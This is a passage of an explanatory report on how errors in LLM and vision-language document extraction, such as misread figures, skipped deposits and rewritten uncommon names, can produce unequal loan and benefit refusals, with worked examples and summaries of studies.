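# Bias from LLM Document Extraction in Automated Decisions

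## Reading documents for an automated decision

Document extraction turns a page such as a pay stub, tax form, lease or identity card into named data fields that a computer can use. Lenders, public agencies and insurers long had clerks type in the data, and later used optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts an image of text into characters. In the past few years, many have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some use a language model to pick the fields out of OCR text. Others use a vision-language model, which also accepts images and can read the page directly.

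The lender then applies a fixed decision rule, such as a minimum monthly income, to the fields. The rule is simple enough that anyone with the file can check whether the lender applied it. The extraction layer, the software that reads the document and returns the fields, is much harder to check. If it misreads some people's documents more often than others', the lender can refuse more applicants from one group than from another, even when it applies the same rule to everyone.

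### Who uses it now

Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, gives the clearest account from inside the US mortgage system. Its *Asset and Income Modeler (AIM)* instructions say that a lender that wants an automated income assessment from pay stubs and W-2s (the yearly wage statements that US employers issue) must extract the data with its own OCR or a vendor's. A 2024 bulletin introduced this option, and Freddie Mac named Gateless as the first service provider for it. Freddie Mac mentions only OCR, so it is unclear how many lenders' OCR uses a language model.

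Figure Lending issued about 90,000 home-equity credit lines in 2025, worth some $8.3 billion, on a platform that combines its own generative models with models from Google and OpenAI. Its chief data officer, Ruben Padron, says in BizTech's *Generative AI Speeds Lending and Customer Service Across Finance* (2026) that the platform is "behind almost everything, from document processing to direct-to-customer interactions". The article reports that the platform handles long legal documents in under six seconds with over 99.5% accuracy, but does not define accuracy. If accuracy is measured per field and errors are independent, a file of forty fields would have up to an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong value (1 − 0.995⁴⁰).

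Other companies describe smaller steps, or describe them vaguely. The head of mortgage banking at Univest Bank and Trust, a mid-Atlantic lender, told WTOP (*No Broker, No Bank, No Problem*, 2026) that AI helps "put together the picture of complex tax returns". Rocket Companies (2026), which owns the lender Rocket Mortgage, reported that an AI platform for its loan officers processed more than 5 million documents a month, but did not explain what the processing involved. *Rocket Taps AWS Automation to Boost Processing Times* (Dohnert, 2026) reported that Rocket Companies' affiliate Rocket Close has tried out data extraction from complex mortgage documents with Amazon Web Services. The online lending marketplace Upstart says more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its part. This suggests that a person may rarely look at the documents, though the figure covers the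 loan as a whole and does not show how Upstart reads them.

Applications for public benefits involve much the same paperwork. At a March 2026 hearing on SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators that the department was deploying an OCR tool to scan papers such as pay stubs and enter the data, which a person would then verify. In Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), a department spokeswoman said that the department had used OCR for several years and that a newer AI case reader runs on Google's Vertex AI. She added that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

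Michigan's reasons for buying the case reader affect which mistakes the state is likely to look for. Under a 2025 federal law, states must pay a share of SNAP benefits based on their payment error rate, which does not count wrongful rejections. SNAP has income ceilings, so an extracted income that is too low costs the state money under this measure, but one so high that it wrongly disqualifies a household does not.

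In 2013, Michigan launched MiDAS, an unemployment system that used no language model but produced bad income figures. It averaged a claimant's whole income instead of using individual paychecks, then flagged the resulting discrepancies as fraud. Michigan Advance reports that the state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and found no fraud in 93% of them.

PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* cites research that found document and data processing to be among the most common federal uses of AI. None of these statements includes a field error rate (the share of extracted values of a given field that differ from the document), either overall or for each group of applicants, so they don't show how well the practice works for different people.

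### One application, from upload to notice

A mortgage applicant might earn a salary at a clinic and bake cakes for sale at weekends. Her upload could run to 30 or 40 pages. *Loan Document Automation*, a blog post by LlamaIndex, which sells document-reading software, lists the contents of a typical upload: the application form, W-2s, three months of bank statements, a tax return with a Schedule C (the form for self-employment income), an appraisal and insurance papers, in whatever order the borrower sent them.

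The software first has to sort the pages by document type. A Schedule C and a bank statement both contain columns of numbers, and a system that confuses them will look for the wrong information.

Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025), in *Problem Solved?*, define document extraction as a function that takes a set of documents and a schema and returns filled-in values. The schema is a list of pairs, each with a field name and a data type, such as "monthly income" and "number". In their test system, the software cuts the document's text into chunks and sends each chunk to a language model with an instruction and the schema. The model returns structured text. The software then discards any reply it cannot parse, merges the replies from different chunks, renames fields that the model has labelled slightly wrong, and tidies dates and capitals. A value can go missing or change at any of these last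 steps, after the model has read the page.

These choices matter a good deal, and two lenders can license the same model and end up with quite different error rates. With the same language model, a tuned set-up scored 13.3 points higher than an ordinary one on one collection of forms and 37.5 points higher on another. The scores are on a 100-point scale (F1) that combines how many returned values are right with how many true values the system found. Some of the gain may not come from better extraction, since one of the settings was how strictly the test counted a match. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, all now old, and current ones would presumably score higher to begin with.

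The software then validates the extracted data. It may compare an extracted income with a total elsewhere in the document, or attach a confidence score and send doubtful pages to a person. It will usually also check the format, but format checks are weak. In the schema that Colakoglu and colleagues published, the pattern for a signer's name accepts any run of letters, spaces and a few punctuation marks, so it would accept somebody else's name.

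The extracted fields then go to the decision rule. In Freddie Mac's version, the lender submits the OCR data and a report number to get a preliminary income calculation. The lender then enters the same number in Freddie Mac's underwriting software, which returns its assessment on a certificate. A lender with a simpler system only compares monthly income with a minimum.

A US lender that denies an application must give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. The reason is often a stock phrase, such as "insufficient income." If the software misread one of her documents, the result may be a false denial, the refusal of someone whose true document values satisfy the rule. She would have little cause to suspect the error from that phrase, because the notice need not include the number that failed the test.

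### How a language model reads a page

Traditional OCR works roughly character by character. It finds the marks on the page, matches each to a letter or digit, and outputs the result even when it is nonsense. Its mistakes tend to be easy to spot, such as an S in place of a 5 or a digit in a surname.

A vision-language model converts the image into numerical features, and its language model then generates text one piece at a time, based on the image, the text so far, and patterns learned from a very large body of training text. This learned expectation of which text is likely is called the language prior. It helps when a scan is poor, because context can indicate what a smudged word was, but it can also lead the model to write likely text instead of what is on the page. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, raises the related concern that most benchmarks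 use clean modern pages, so a high score may partly reflect a model's skill with familiar language rather than its ability to recover ambiguous text.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested whether vision-language models override the text on the page. They altered about 5% of the characters in English, Chinese and Korean web text and rendered it as 1,455 crisp single-page documents. Some words had their inner letters scrambled ("standard" became "sdanartd"), and others had letters swapped for random or similar-looking ones. A correct transcription would keep the altered spelling. On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for two traditional OCR programs and by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose vision-language models. In 24% of its errors on scrambled words, GPT-5.4-mini restored the normal word without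 indicating the change. None of the OCR programs' errors were of this kind.

A sharper scan would not have helped, since the altered words were clearly legible. The researchers examined the inner workings of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and found that at several stages of processing it gave more weight to the part of the image containing the word when the word was scrambled than when it was normal, yet it still sometimes returned the ordinary spelling.

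Scrambling some words on a page also increased errors on the words left intact. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages. On pages with scrambled words, they got 0.41% and 2.18% of the intact words wrong, respectively. A lender who compared the two models only on clean pages would have found the same error rate for both.

Gemini-3-Flash did about as well as traditional OCR on the English pages, so rewriting may not be inevitable in these models. Most of the other general-purpose models in the test were small, and a lender may use a larger one. However, *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic, in which all five openly downloadable models strayed further from the page than either traditional system. Both experiments tested how faithfully systems transcribe a page, but neither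 used pay stubs or bank statements. Concluding that such errors could put a wrong dollar amount in a loan file requires a further inference, though a fairly small one.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | What the software does | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread value | Finds the right spot and returns the wrong characters | A pay stub shows $4,310 a month; the income field holds $4,130 |
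| Omitted row | Skips a line of a table | The total for a three-page bank statement lacks the payroll deposit at the top of page two |
| Value from the wrong place | Returns a real figure that belongs to another field | Gross revenue on a Schedule C fills the field for the borrower's income |
| Invented value | Returns text that appears nowhere in the document | A photograph blurs the pay amount; the field holds a plausible $3,000 |
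| Blank field | Returns nothing | A borrower corrects her income by hand on the application form, and the software skips the handwriting |

The Schedule C and handwriting examples come from LlamaIndex, which sells a remedy for both problems, so they illustrate what can happen but not how often. Not every extraction error leads to a refusal. The Schedule C error favours the borrower, at least at first, because revenue before expenses makes her look richer than she is.

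*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models invent values they cannot read. Its benchmark contains documents with blurred, covered or faint answer fields, where the right response is to leave out any illegible character. The researchers trained a small model to decline in such cases, and it beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on answers free of invention, which suggests that developers can train models to invent less. Lee and colleagues also found values taken from the wrong place. When Qwen3-VL-4B got a highlighted word completely wrong, it had usually returned another prominent word from the same page.

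A blank field is the easiest of these errors to notice, unless the decision rule treats it as zero. The others leave a number or name in the file that looks ordinary.

Extracted fields can also each be correct but give a wrong result when combined. If our baker traded under one business name last year and a slightly different one the year before, the service provider that processes her tax returns for Freddie Mac's system will treat them as two businesses with one year of history each, even though the software has misread nothing. The lender can ask the provider to reprocess the returns as one business, but only if it notices the problem.

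### What the fields and the rule leave out

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex, as when a loan officer demands a higher income from Black applicants. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice has unequal effects on a protected group, and a person who complains of it does not have to show intent. Unequal extraction errors fit disparate impact more naturally, because they can occur without anyone at the lender choosing them or knowing about them. The 2026 change to Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, raises the separate question of how far US lending law still covers disparate impact.

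Suppose an auditor receives the extracted fields and the decision rule. Let *x* be the monthly income on the applicant's documents, *x̂* the income in the extracted field, and *t* the minimum. The lender approves when *x̂* ≥ *t*. With *t* at $4,200, the pay stub in the table gives *x* = 4,310 and *x̂* = 4,130, so the lender refuses. The auditor can repeat the comparison and get the same result. She can also confirm that the rule doesn't use race, that the income field is complete, and that it holds a number in a sensible range. But she can't detect a false denial, which occurs when *x* ≥ *t* > *x̂*, because her data doesn't include *x*.

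Comparing groups at the same recorded income, a natural test for unfair treatment, would not reveal the error. The applicant whose income was misread is matched with someone who really earns $4,130, and because the lender refused both, they appear to have been treated equally. A gap in overall approval rates would still be visible, but the lender could attribute it to the refused group's lower recorded incomes, and the file would support that explanation.

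Finding the error requires comparing the extracted value with the pay stub. Some systems make this easier by storing a page number next to each extracted value, as LlamaIndex describes for its own product, but the page number only helps if the lender has kept the page.

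## A neutral loan rule applied to misread bank statements

The numbers in this example are invented. An online lender offers credit lines to small businesses whose bank statements show average monthly deposits of at least $10,000. Its software reads the statements and adds up the deposits, and the decision rule compares the average with the minimum. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 truly meet the rule.

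Sometimes the software skips a deposit, which causes the rule to fail 2% of qualified applicants in group A and 12% in group B. It also sometimes counts too much money, perhaps because a line at the bottom of one page appears again at the top of the next, which causes the rule to pass 1% of unqualified applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
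| Truly meet the rule | 600 | 600 |
| Qualified and approved | 588 | 528 |
| Qualified but refused (false denials) | 12 | 72 |
| Unqualified but approved | 4 | 4 |
| All approvals | 592 | 532 |

The adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, is 0.532 / 0.592, or 0.90. If the software had read every statement correctly, the ratio would have been 1.

A qualified applicant in group B is six times as likely to be refused as one in group A. About 15% of the refusals in group B are mistakes (72 of 468), compared with 3% in group A (12 of 408). An auditor who applied the rough warning line of 0.80 that US employment regulators have long used would still pass this lender, because its ratio is 0.90. The ratio is close to 1 despite the difference in mistakes because most applicants in both groups get the correct decision.

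The 2% and 12% are assumptions. Such a difference could arise if the groups use different banks. *AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of reading statements from six Malaysian banks for small-business credit scoring. Its own method, which matches each page to a template, read all five header fields perfectly. The best of 15 combinations of OCR and GPT models read four fields perfectly but scored 94.8% on the address, and the rival methods did worse on some banks' layouts than on others. Template matching presumably requires someone to prepare a template first, so it might be less accurate for customers of a small credit union. The results make it plausible that accuracy depends on where someone banks. But the researchers, who work for the company that built the system, did not compare business owners by ethnicity or any other group, so extending the results to protected groups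 is an inference.

### Splitting the approval gap

For any group, the approval rate is

approval rate = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*u*

where *q* is the share of applicants who truly qualify, *f* is the false denial rate among those who qualify, and *u* is the false approval rate among those who don't. For group B this gives 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.532.

In the example, both groups had the same *q* to isolate the effect of the errors, but real groups will usually differ. Suppose only 500 of group B's applicants truly have $10,000 in monthly deposits, and the error rates stay the same. The lender now approves 445 of them, the gap with group A grows to 14.7 percentage points, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Some of that gap would exist even if the software made no mistakes.

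The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting such gaps in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, set it out for two groups divided into categories. One part of the gap comes from how many people each group has in each category, and the rest comes from different outcomes within the same category. With "truly qualified" and "truly unqualified" as the categories, the split is:

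- From qualification: (qA − qB) × (1 − mean *f* − mean *u*) = 0.10 × 0.92 = 9.2 points
- From errors: mean *q* × (fB − fA) + (1 − mean *q*) × (uA − uB) = 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0 = 5.5 points

Each mean is the simple average of the two groups' values. In the original example, both groups have the same *q*, so the qualification part is zero and errors account for all 6 points.

The averaging is a convention. If group A's error rates are the standard for the qualification part, qualification accounts for 9.7 points of the gap and errors account for 5.0. With group B's rates, the figures are 8.7 and 6.0. Under any of these conventions, the errors account for at least a third of the gap.

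The lender could fairly say that the software did not cause the 9.2 points. Whether a $10,000 minimum is justified is a separate question. As with the misread pay stub, an auditor who has only the extracted figures can't separate those 9.2 points from the rest of the 14.7-point gap. In the extracted figures, 44.5% of group B appears to qualify, so the whole gap looks like a difference in deposits.

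### Missed deposits and missed debts

Skipping a row hurts the applicant only if the row would have helped her. Suppose the same lender had a cap on monthly loan repayments instead of a minimum for deposits, and 600 applicants in each group were truly under the cap. Skipping repayments could then only cause the software to pass people who are over the cap. If it wrongly passes 2% of those people in group A and 12% in group B, the lender approves 608 and 648 applicants. The approval ratio is now 1.07 in group B's favour, even though the software is still worse at reading group B's statements.

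This may not be good for group B. Forty more people in group B than in group A would have loans that the lender's rule was meant to prevent, and some of them may struggle to repay.

Errors in both directions can also cancel in the totals. In the original example, suppose over-reading passed 16% of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 1%. The lender would then approve 528 + 64 = 592 people in group B, the same number as in group A. The adverse impact ratio would be 1.00, even though the lender would still have rejected 72 qualified applicants in group B.

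In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models questions that loan officers put to a mortgage assistant, such as which deposits on a bank statement count as large. The models received the statements as clean structured data, so the test covers only the step after reading, when software decides what each transaction is.

When asked to list transactions, all seven models added wrong ones far more often than they left out correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro added at least one wrong transaction on 36.7% of list questions and never left out a correct one. GPT-5.5 added wrong ones on 34.7% and left out correct ones on 1.3%. The test's design contributes to this pattern to some extent, because the correct answer to half of the list questions was an empty list, which leaves nothing to omit, and the average statement had about 34 transactions to choose from.

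Whether an added item helps or hurts the borrower again depends on the list. An ordinary purchase on a list of debts makes her look worse, while a transfer from savings on a list of income makes her look better. The lender can also partly control the balance between adding wrong items and missing correct ones. When the researchers had Gemini rate its confidence in each transaction and discarded everything below the top rating, it added wrong items on fewer questions (29.3%) but began to drop correct ones (3.3%).

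The errors also tended to repeat. The researchers made different versions of the documents for each question. When Gemini got one version wrong, it got the other wrong 76% of the time, compared with 7% when it got the first one right. Running Gemini a second time would therefore catch few of these mistakes, and an applicant whose records are misread this month may well have them misread again next month.

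Toles and colleagues also found a case where the added items depended on names. They inserted deposits that were identical except for the sender's name and asked which deposits "could be of foreign origin". Averaged over the seven models, the answers included 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of deposits from people with non-English names. When the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, the models flagged 92.4%. A sender's name in Chinese characters is arguably some evidence that money came from abroad, and the question asked only which deposits "could be" foreign. The models still flagged 52.9% of the deposits when the researchers wrote the same names in Latin letters, and they flagged 46.4% of deposits from people with Spanish and French names.

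If a lender leaves foreign deposits out of the total until the applicant documents them, this would raise *f* for people whose customers or relatives have such names. The experiment measured only the flag, not the lender's decision. Tidalwave, a mortgage-AI company, helped fund the research and employs several of the researchers.

### Applicants near the threshold

If the minimum is $10,000 in average monthly deposits, a business that averages $30,000 still passes when the software misses $5,000 a month, but one that averages $10,100 is wrongly denied when it misses $200. If the software understates an applicant's average by an amount *e*, it causes a false denial only when the true average is between the minimum and the minimum plus *e*.

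Equal reading errors can therefore produce the unequal outcomes in the first table. Suppose the software understates every qualified applicant's average by exactly $400. Group A has 12 applicants with true averages from $10,000 up to $10,400, and group B has 72. The lender wrongly refuses all of these applicants. An auditor who compared only the size or frequency of the errors would find no difference between the groups.

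The way people receive their money can have a similar effect. If the software misses one deposit in a hundred, independently and regardless of whose it is, an applicant with two large deposits in a month has about a 2% chance of having at least one missed (1 − 0.99²). An applicant who reaches the same total through thirteen smaller deposits has about a 12% chance (1 − 0.99¹³). Each missed deposit removes only about 8% of the second applicant's total, instead of half, so it matters only if she is close to the minimum. If many people in her group are close to it, the group will have a much higher false denial rate, even though the software treats every row alike.

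*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that small errors in statistical risk estimates can also change decisions near a threshold, which makes fairness measures based on those decisions harder to estimate reliably.

According to *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, the median US credit score is 743 for White people, 604 for Black people, 671 for Hispanic people and 768 for Asian people. If a lender's cutoff is 660 and an error lowers everyone's score by 20 points, the median Hispanic person would now fail, the median White or Asian person would still pass, and the median Black person would have failed anyway. A group far below a cutoff can therefore have fewer false denials than a group just above it. But medians don't show how many people are close to the cutoff, so a lender would need the full distribution of its own applicants' scores to work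 out who is exposed.

### When the lender fits a model to noisy data

Some lenders replace the fixed minimum with a statistical model trained on data from past borrowers. Ng and colleagues did this with their extracted bank data. With such a model, equal errors can have unequal effects even without a threshold.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, worked out when this happens for linear regression under conditions about as favourable as possible. Let *x* be an applicant's true value and *x̂* = *x* + *ε* the recorded one, where *ε* is random error. The outcome to predict is *y* = *α* + *βx*, with the same *α* and *β* for everybody. The errors average zero, have the same distribution in both groups and are unrelated to anything else. The model has unlimited data and doesn't know who belongs to which group.

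Noise makes the recorded values look more spread out than the true ones, so least squares fits a flatter line. The slope shrinks from *β* to (1 − *λ*)*β*, where

*λ* = Var(*ε*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(*ε*)).

A flatter line pulls predictions towards the overall average. In the paper's example, the outcome equals the true value, one group averages 1, and a group half its size averages 4. Noise with variance 1 lowers the slope to 8/11, about 0.73. The model then predicts an average of 1.27 for the group that really averages 1, and 3.45 for the group that really averages 4.

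In general, with one input, the groups' average prediction errors differ by *λβ* times the difference between their true averages. Their average squared errors, which measure overall accuracy, differ by

(*λβ*)² × |difference in variances − difference in group shares × (difference in averages)²|.

Two groups with the same average, spread and size would be affected equally. More data doesn't help, because the formulas already assume an infinite amount.

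With noisy data, the model underestimates the group with the higher average and overestimates the group with the lower one. If group B's businesses had lower deposits on average, and higher deposits predicted better repayment, equal noise would make group B look somewhat safer than it is. The disadvantage for a minority is less accurate predictions. If the groups have equal variances, the smaller one has larger squared errors because the fitted line is closer to the majority.

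Omitted deposits also break one of the conditions, because they always lower the total, so the errors don't average zero. Khani and Liang cover such errors in an appendix, where the difference in average prediction error has an additional term equal to the fitted slope times the difference between the groups' average reading errors. If the software understates group B's deposits by $400 more than group A's, this lowers group B's average prediction relative to group A's by $400 times the slope. If group B's true deposits are also lower, this works against the flattening effect, and either effect can be larger.

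The researchers then added noise to three real datasets where their assumptions hold only roughly:

| Dataset | Records | Outcome predicted | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| US communities | 1,994 | Crime rate | Race |
| Law students | 20,798 | Final grade average | Race; sex |
| Secondary school students | 649 | Final grade | Sex |

Noise widened the gap in squared error for the communities, where the groups differ a lot in both average and spread. It made no difference for law students compared by sex, where the two groups have nearly identical averages. When law students were compared by race, the minority's disadvantage in squared error grew with the noise if the model didn't use race. White students were 86% of the sample. This result doesn't fit the paper's introduction, which describes the law school data as a case where noise has no effect. For the secondary school students,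 noise widened the gap in average error but not in squared error.

Telling the model each person's group removes the difference in average error, but two people from different groups with the same true record then get different predictions. A US lender that did this with race would be engaging in disparate treatment.

None of the datasets involves loans or documents, and the mathematics doesn't apply directly to a lender with a fixed minimum, because such a lender doesn't fit a line to data. The warning that equal field error rates don't guarantee equal treatment still applies, and the threshold example shows this with much simpler arithmetic.

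### Noisier credit data in the US mortgage market

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, provide the best large-scale evidence on what happens when lenders have worse information about some groups. They linked credit bureau records on 50 million anonymous US consumers to property deeds, lender data and a marketing database. Because most US credit files don't record race, Blattner and Nelson estimated it from names and addresses with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). They counted applicants in the bottom quarter by estimated income as low-income.

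The researchers tested how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, about 7% lower. It was 9% lower for low-income applicants than for the rest.

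Differences in credit files accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap. Scores were less accurate for people with few accounts, a past default or only certain types of loan, and minority and low-income applicants more often had such files. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Blattner and Nelson also tested whether a poor model, such as one that fits the majority best, could explain the gap. They built their own models from 219 credit report variables and found that training a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight, left the gap almost unchanged.

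To estimate the effect on approvals, the researchers modelled a lender that judges an applicant's true risk from two noisy signals, the credit score and everything else in the application. They measured the risk of borrowers at the edge of approval using the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators examine whether banks serve lower-income areas. Banks approve more loans in those areas shortly before an examination, and the default rate among the extra borrowers was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. The estimates are imprecise, but they give no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard of risk. In that respect the setting resembles the invented lender, which applies one rule to everyone.

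In the fitted model, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. The researchers then recalculated approvals as if the scores were equally precise:

| | Non-minority | Minority | Minority, with equally precise scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 54.5% | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Wrongful refusals | 3.2% | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Wrongful approvals | 2.7% | 14.1% | 5.1% |

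A refusal is wrongful here if a lender that knew the applicant's exact probability of default would have approved the loan. Blattner and Nelson describe the rates as shares of denied and approved loans. More precise scores closed about half of the approval gap for minority applicants.

For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points. It cut wrongful approvals from 9.9% to 5.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 6.2% to 8.6%. Better information can therefore cause some people to lose loans they were getting because of errors, just as correcting the invented lender's software would remove its four wrongful approvals in each group. The low-income estimates are less certain because the examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to that group.

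All these approval figures depend on the model, which assumes bell-shaped distributions of risk and noise and leaves out interest rates. Treating default as a neutral measure of risk is also complicated. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found that among people with past credit problems, a lower score itself makes default more likely. This effect accounts for at least 13% of the relationship between score and default in that group.

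### How a thin file differs from a misread page

Blattner and Nelson tested how poor data affects decisions and, through them, group outcomes. They did not study how software reads documents. Their results show that unequal noise can have large effects in a real credit market, but their 8-point gain does not measure what more accurate document reading would achieve.

A thin credit file, one with few accounts or a short history, lacks information that may not exist anywhere. Someone who has never had a loan, for example, has no repayment record to find. When software misreads a bank statement, the correct deposits are still printed on it, and a person or a better program can recover them. Software can often check the reading automatically, because the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal the closing balance. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*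 (2025) describes this kind of check for government accounts, where columns must add up to printed totals, and notes that it can locate errors as well as detect them. A lender that ran the check would catch most single skipped deposits, but it would miss a transaction that the software read correctly and put in the wrong category.

The lender in Blattner and Nelson's model knows how unreliable each group's scores are and gives noisier scores less weight, whereas the invented lender treats $9,800 from a badly read statement the same as $9,800 from a perfectly read one. The model's noise is also equally likely to raise or lower a score, while a skipped deposit can only lower the total.

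The two problems can still make each other worse. When Blattner and Nelson removed everything except the credit score from their model, wrongful refusals of minority applicants rose from 9.7% to 14.0%, and those of low-income applicants doubled to 12.6%. The other information, which includes the ratio of debts to income, had partly made up for weak scores. Lenders get much of it from pay stubs, tax forms and bank statements. If software misreads these documents more often for people with thin files, it makes the information those people most need less reliable.

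A mistaken refusal can also affect the applicant's credit file. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores predict more accurately for people who have had a mortgage, so an applicant wrongly refused one is left with a less informative file. If she applies elsewhere, the new lender's credit check may count against her. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that one additional counted check lowers a score by five points on average, and that among people with past credit problems it raises the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years.

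## Handwritten leases and the rewriting of uncommon names

Reading errors can differ between groups because of people's names. Westermann and Savelka (2024) came across this in *Analyzing Images of Legal Documents* while testing whether tenants could photograph their paperwork and have a language model extract the details for a legal claim, instead of typing them in. They used the first page of Ontario's standard lease and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

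The researchers filled in the lease for three imaginary tenancies. The first had common English names, such as Robert Edwards and Michelle Allen. The second had names they considered less common: Amy Liu, Russell Moran and Caleb Joon. The third had names that resembled more common ones, such as Jame Wane and Ishan Douglasson.

Each tenancy came in five versions. One was a screenshot of the typed form. For the other four, a neat and a sloppy handwritten copy were each photographed once with a 2022 phone in good light and once with a 2017 budget phone in poor light. This made 15 images with 14 fields each. GPT-4o had instructions to return the values "exactly as they appear", and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the form exactly, ignoring capitalization.

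GPT-4o got 89% of the fields right in the first tenancy, 71% in the second and 59% in the third. It scored 98% on the typed forms and 60% on sloppy handwriting photographed with the old phone. Westermann and Savelka noticed that it often turned uncommon names into more common ones, changing Jame to Jane and Wane to Wayne. Other changes were harder to explain. Douglasson became Donaldson, and Farmer sometimes became Sampath, which is not a more common name in Ontario.

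### How far names explain the fall

Names can't explain the whole fall, because the second tenancy was also missing a piece of information and the third was missing several. For example, GPT-4o never correctly identified whether the third tenancy's unit was a condominium.

Six of the 14 fields hold names. Based on the published results for each field, average accuracy on those six fell from 97% in the first tenancy to 67% in the second and 40% in the third, while accuracy on the other eight fell only from 83% to 75% to 73%. Name fields therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the drop between the first tenancy and the third.

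GPT-4o read every typed name correctly, even Jame Wane. All of its mistakes with names were on the handwritten forms:

| Tenancy | Handwritten name fields read correctly |
|---|---|
| Common English names | 23 of 24 |
| Less common names | 14 of 24 |
| Names resembling common ones | 6 of 24 |

The last row includes a first name that the researchers left blank, so it isn't purely a test of names. The second tenancy allows a fairer comparison, because its common first names and less common surnames were in the same photographs of the same pages. GPT-4o got 11 of 12 right for Amy, Russell and Caleb, but only 3 of 12 for Liu, Moran and Joon.

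These numbers are tiny. The 12 surnames are really only three, each written out twice and photographed twice, so one badly formed letter could account for several errors. The experiment also did not include a human reader or a traditional OCR program. Many people might also read a handwritten Jame as Jane, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the language model.

The other fields partly support the idea that GPT-4o did better when it could guess. It got the city right in every image, and a reader who can make out a few letters of "Toronto" can supply the rest. It read only one of the 12 handwritten street numbers correctly, and nothing else on a lease indicates what a street number should be. But it got 93% of the apartment numbers right, and Westermann and Savelka say that even the neatly written street numbers were hard to read.

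The experiment tested only the extraction of information from documents into fields. The researchers did not choose names to represent ethnic groups, and no decision depended on the results. They warned, however, that a preference for common names could introduce bias if developers don't test for it.

### Restoring scrambled words

When a model misreads handwriting, it is hard to tell whether it failed to recognise a letter or recognised it and replaced it with another. FaithC4, the test by Lee and colleagues, avoids this problem by using altered words that are clearly printed. It covered 15 systems: eight general-purpose vision-language models, five specialised for reading documents, and two traditional OCR programs.

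olmOCR-2, one of the models specialized for documents, changed some scrambled English words back to their usual form, such as "sdanartd" to "standard". These changes made up 58.63% of its errors on scrambled words, compared with 0.00% for both Gemini-3-Flash and the traditional programs.

The paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but its categories cover only the words that a system got wrong. Multiplying them by each system's error rate gives a rough estimate of how often it restored a scrambled word:

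| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restored the usual word | Scrambled words restored (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2 (document specialist) | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
| olmOCR-2 (document specialist) | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

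On clear print, even the worst of these systems restored only about one scrambled word in 20. Lee and colleagues attribute the rewriting to the language prior, which they expect to be weaker in document-specialist models. That doesn't fit the table very well, since specialist models have the two highest shares of rewriting errors.

A larger model may not solve the problem. In the Qwen3.5 model family, scrambling raised the word error rate by 1.48 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.44 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. Telling the model not to correct anything helped more. In Qwen3-VL-4B, this instruction cut the increase from 2.04 points to 1.07, although it raised the error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. GPT-4o received a similar instruction in the lease experiment but still changed Jame to Jane.

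### Inside one model

To find out when rewriting happens, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model processes its input in 36 successive layers, each producing a long list of numbers. They used cosine similarity to compare the lists for a page with an altered word with those for the same page with the normal word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

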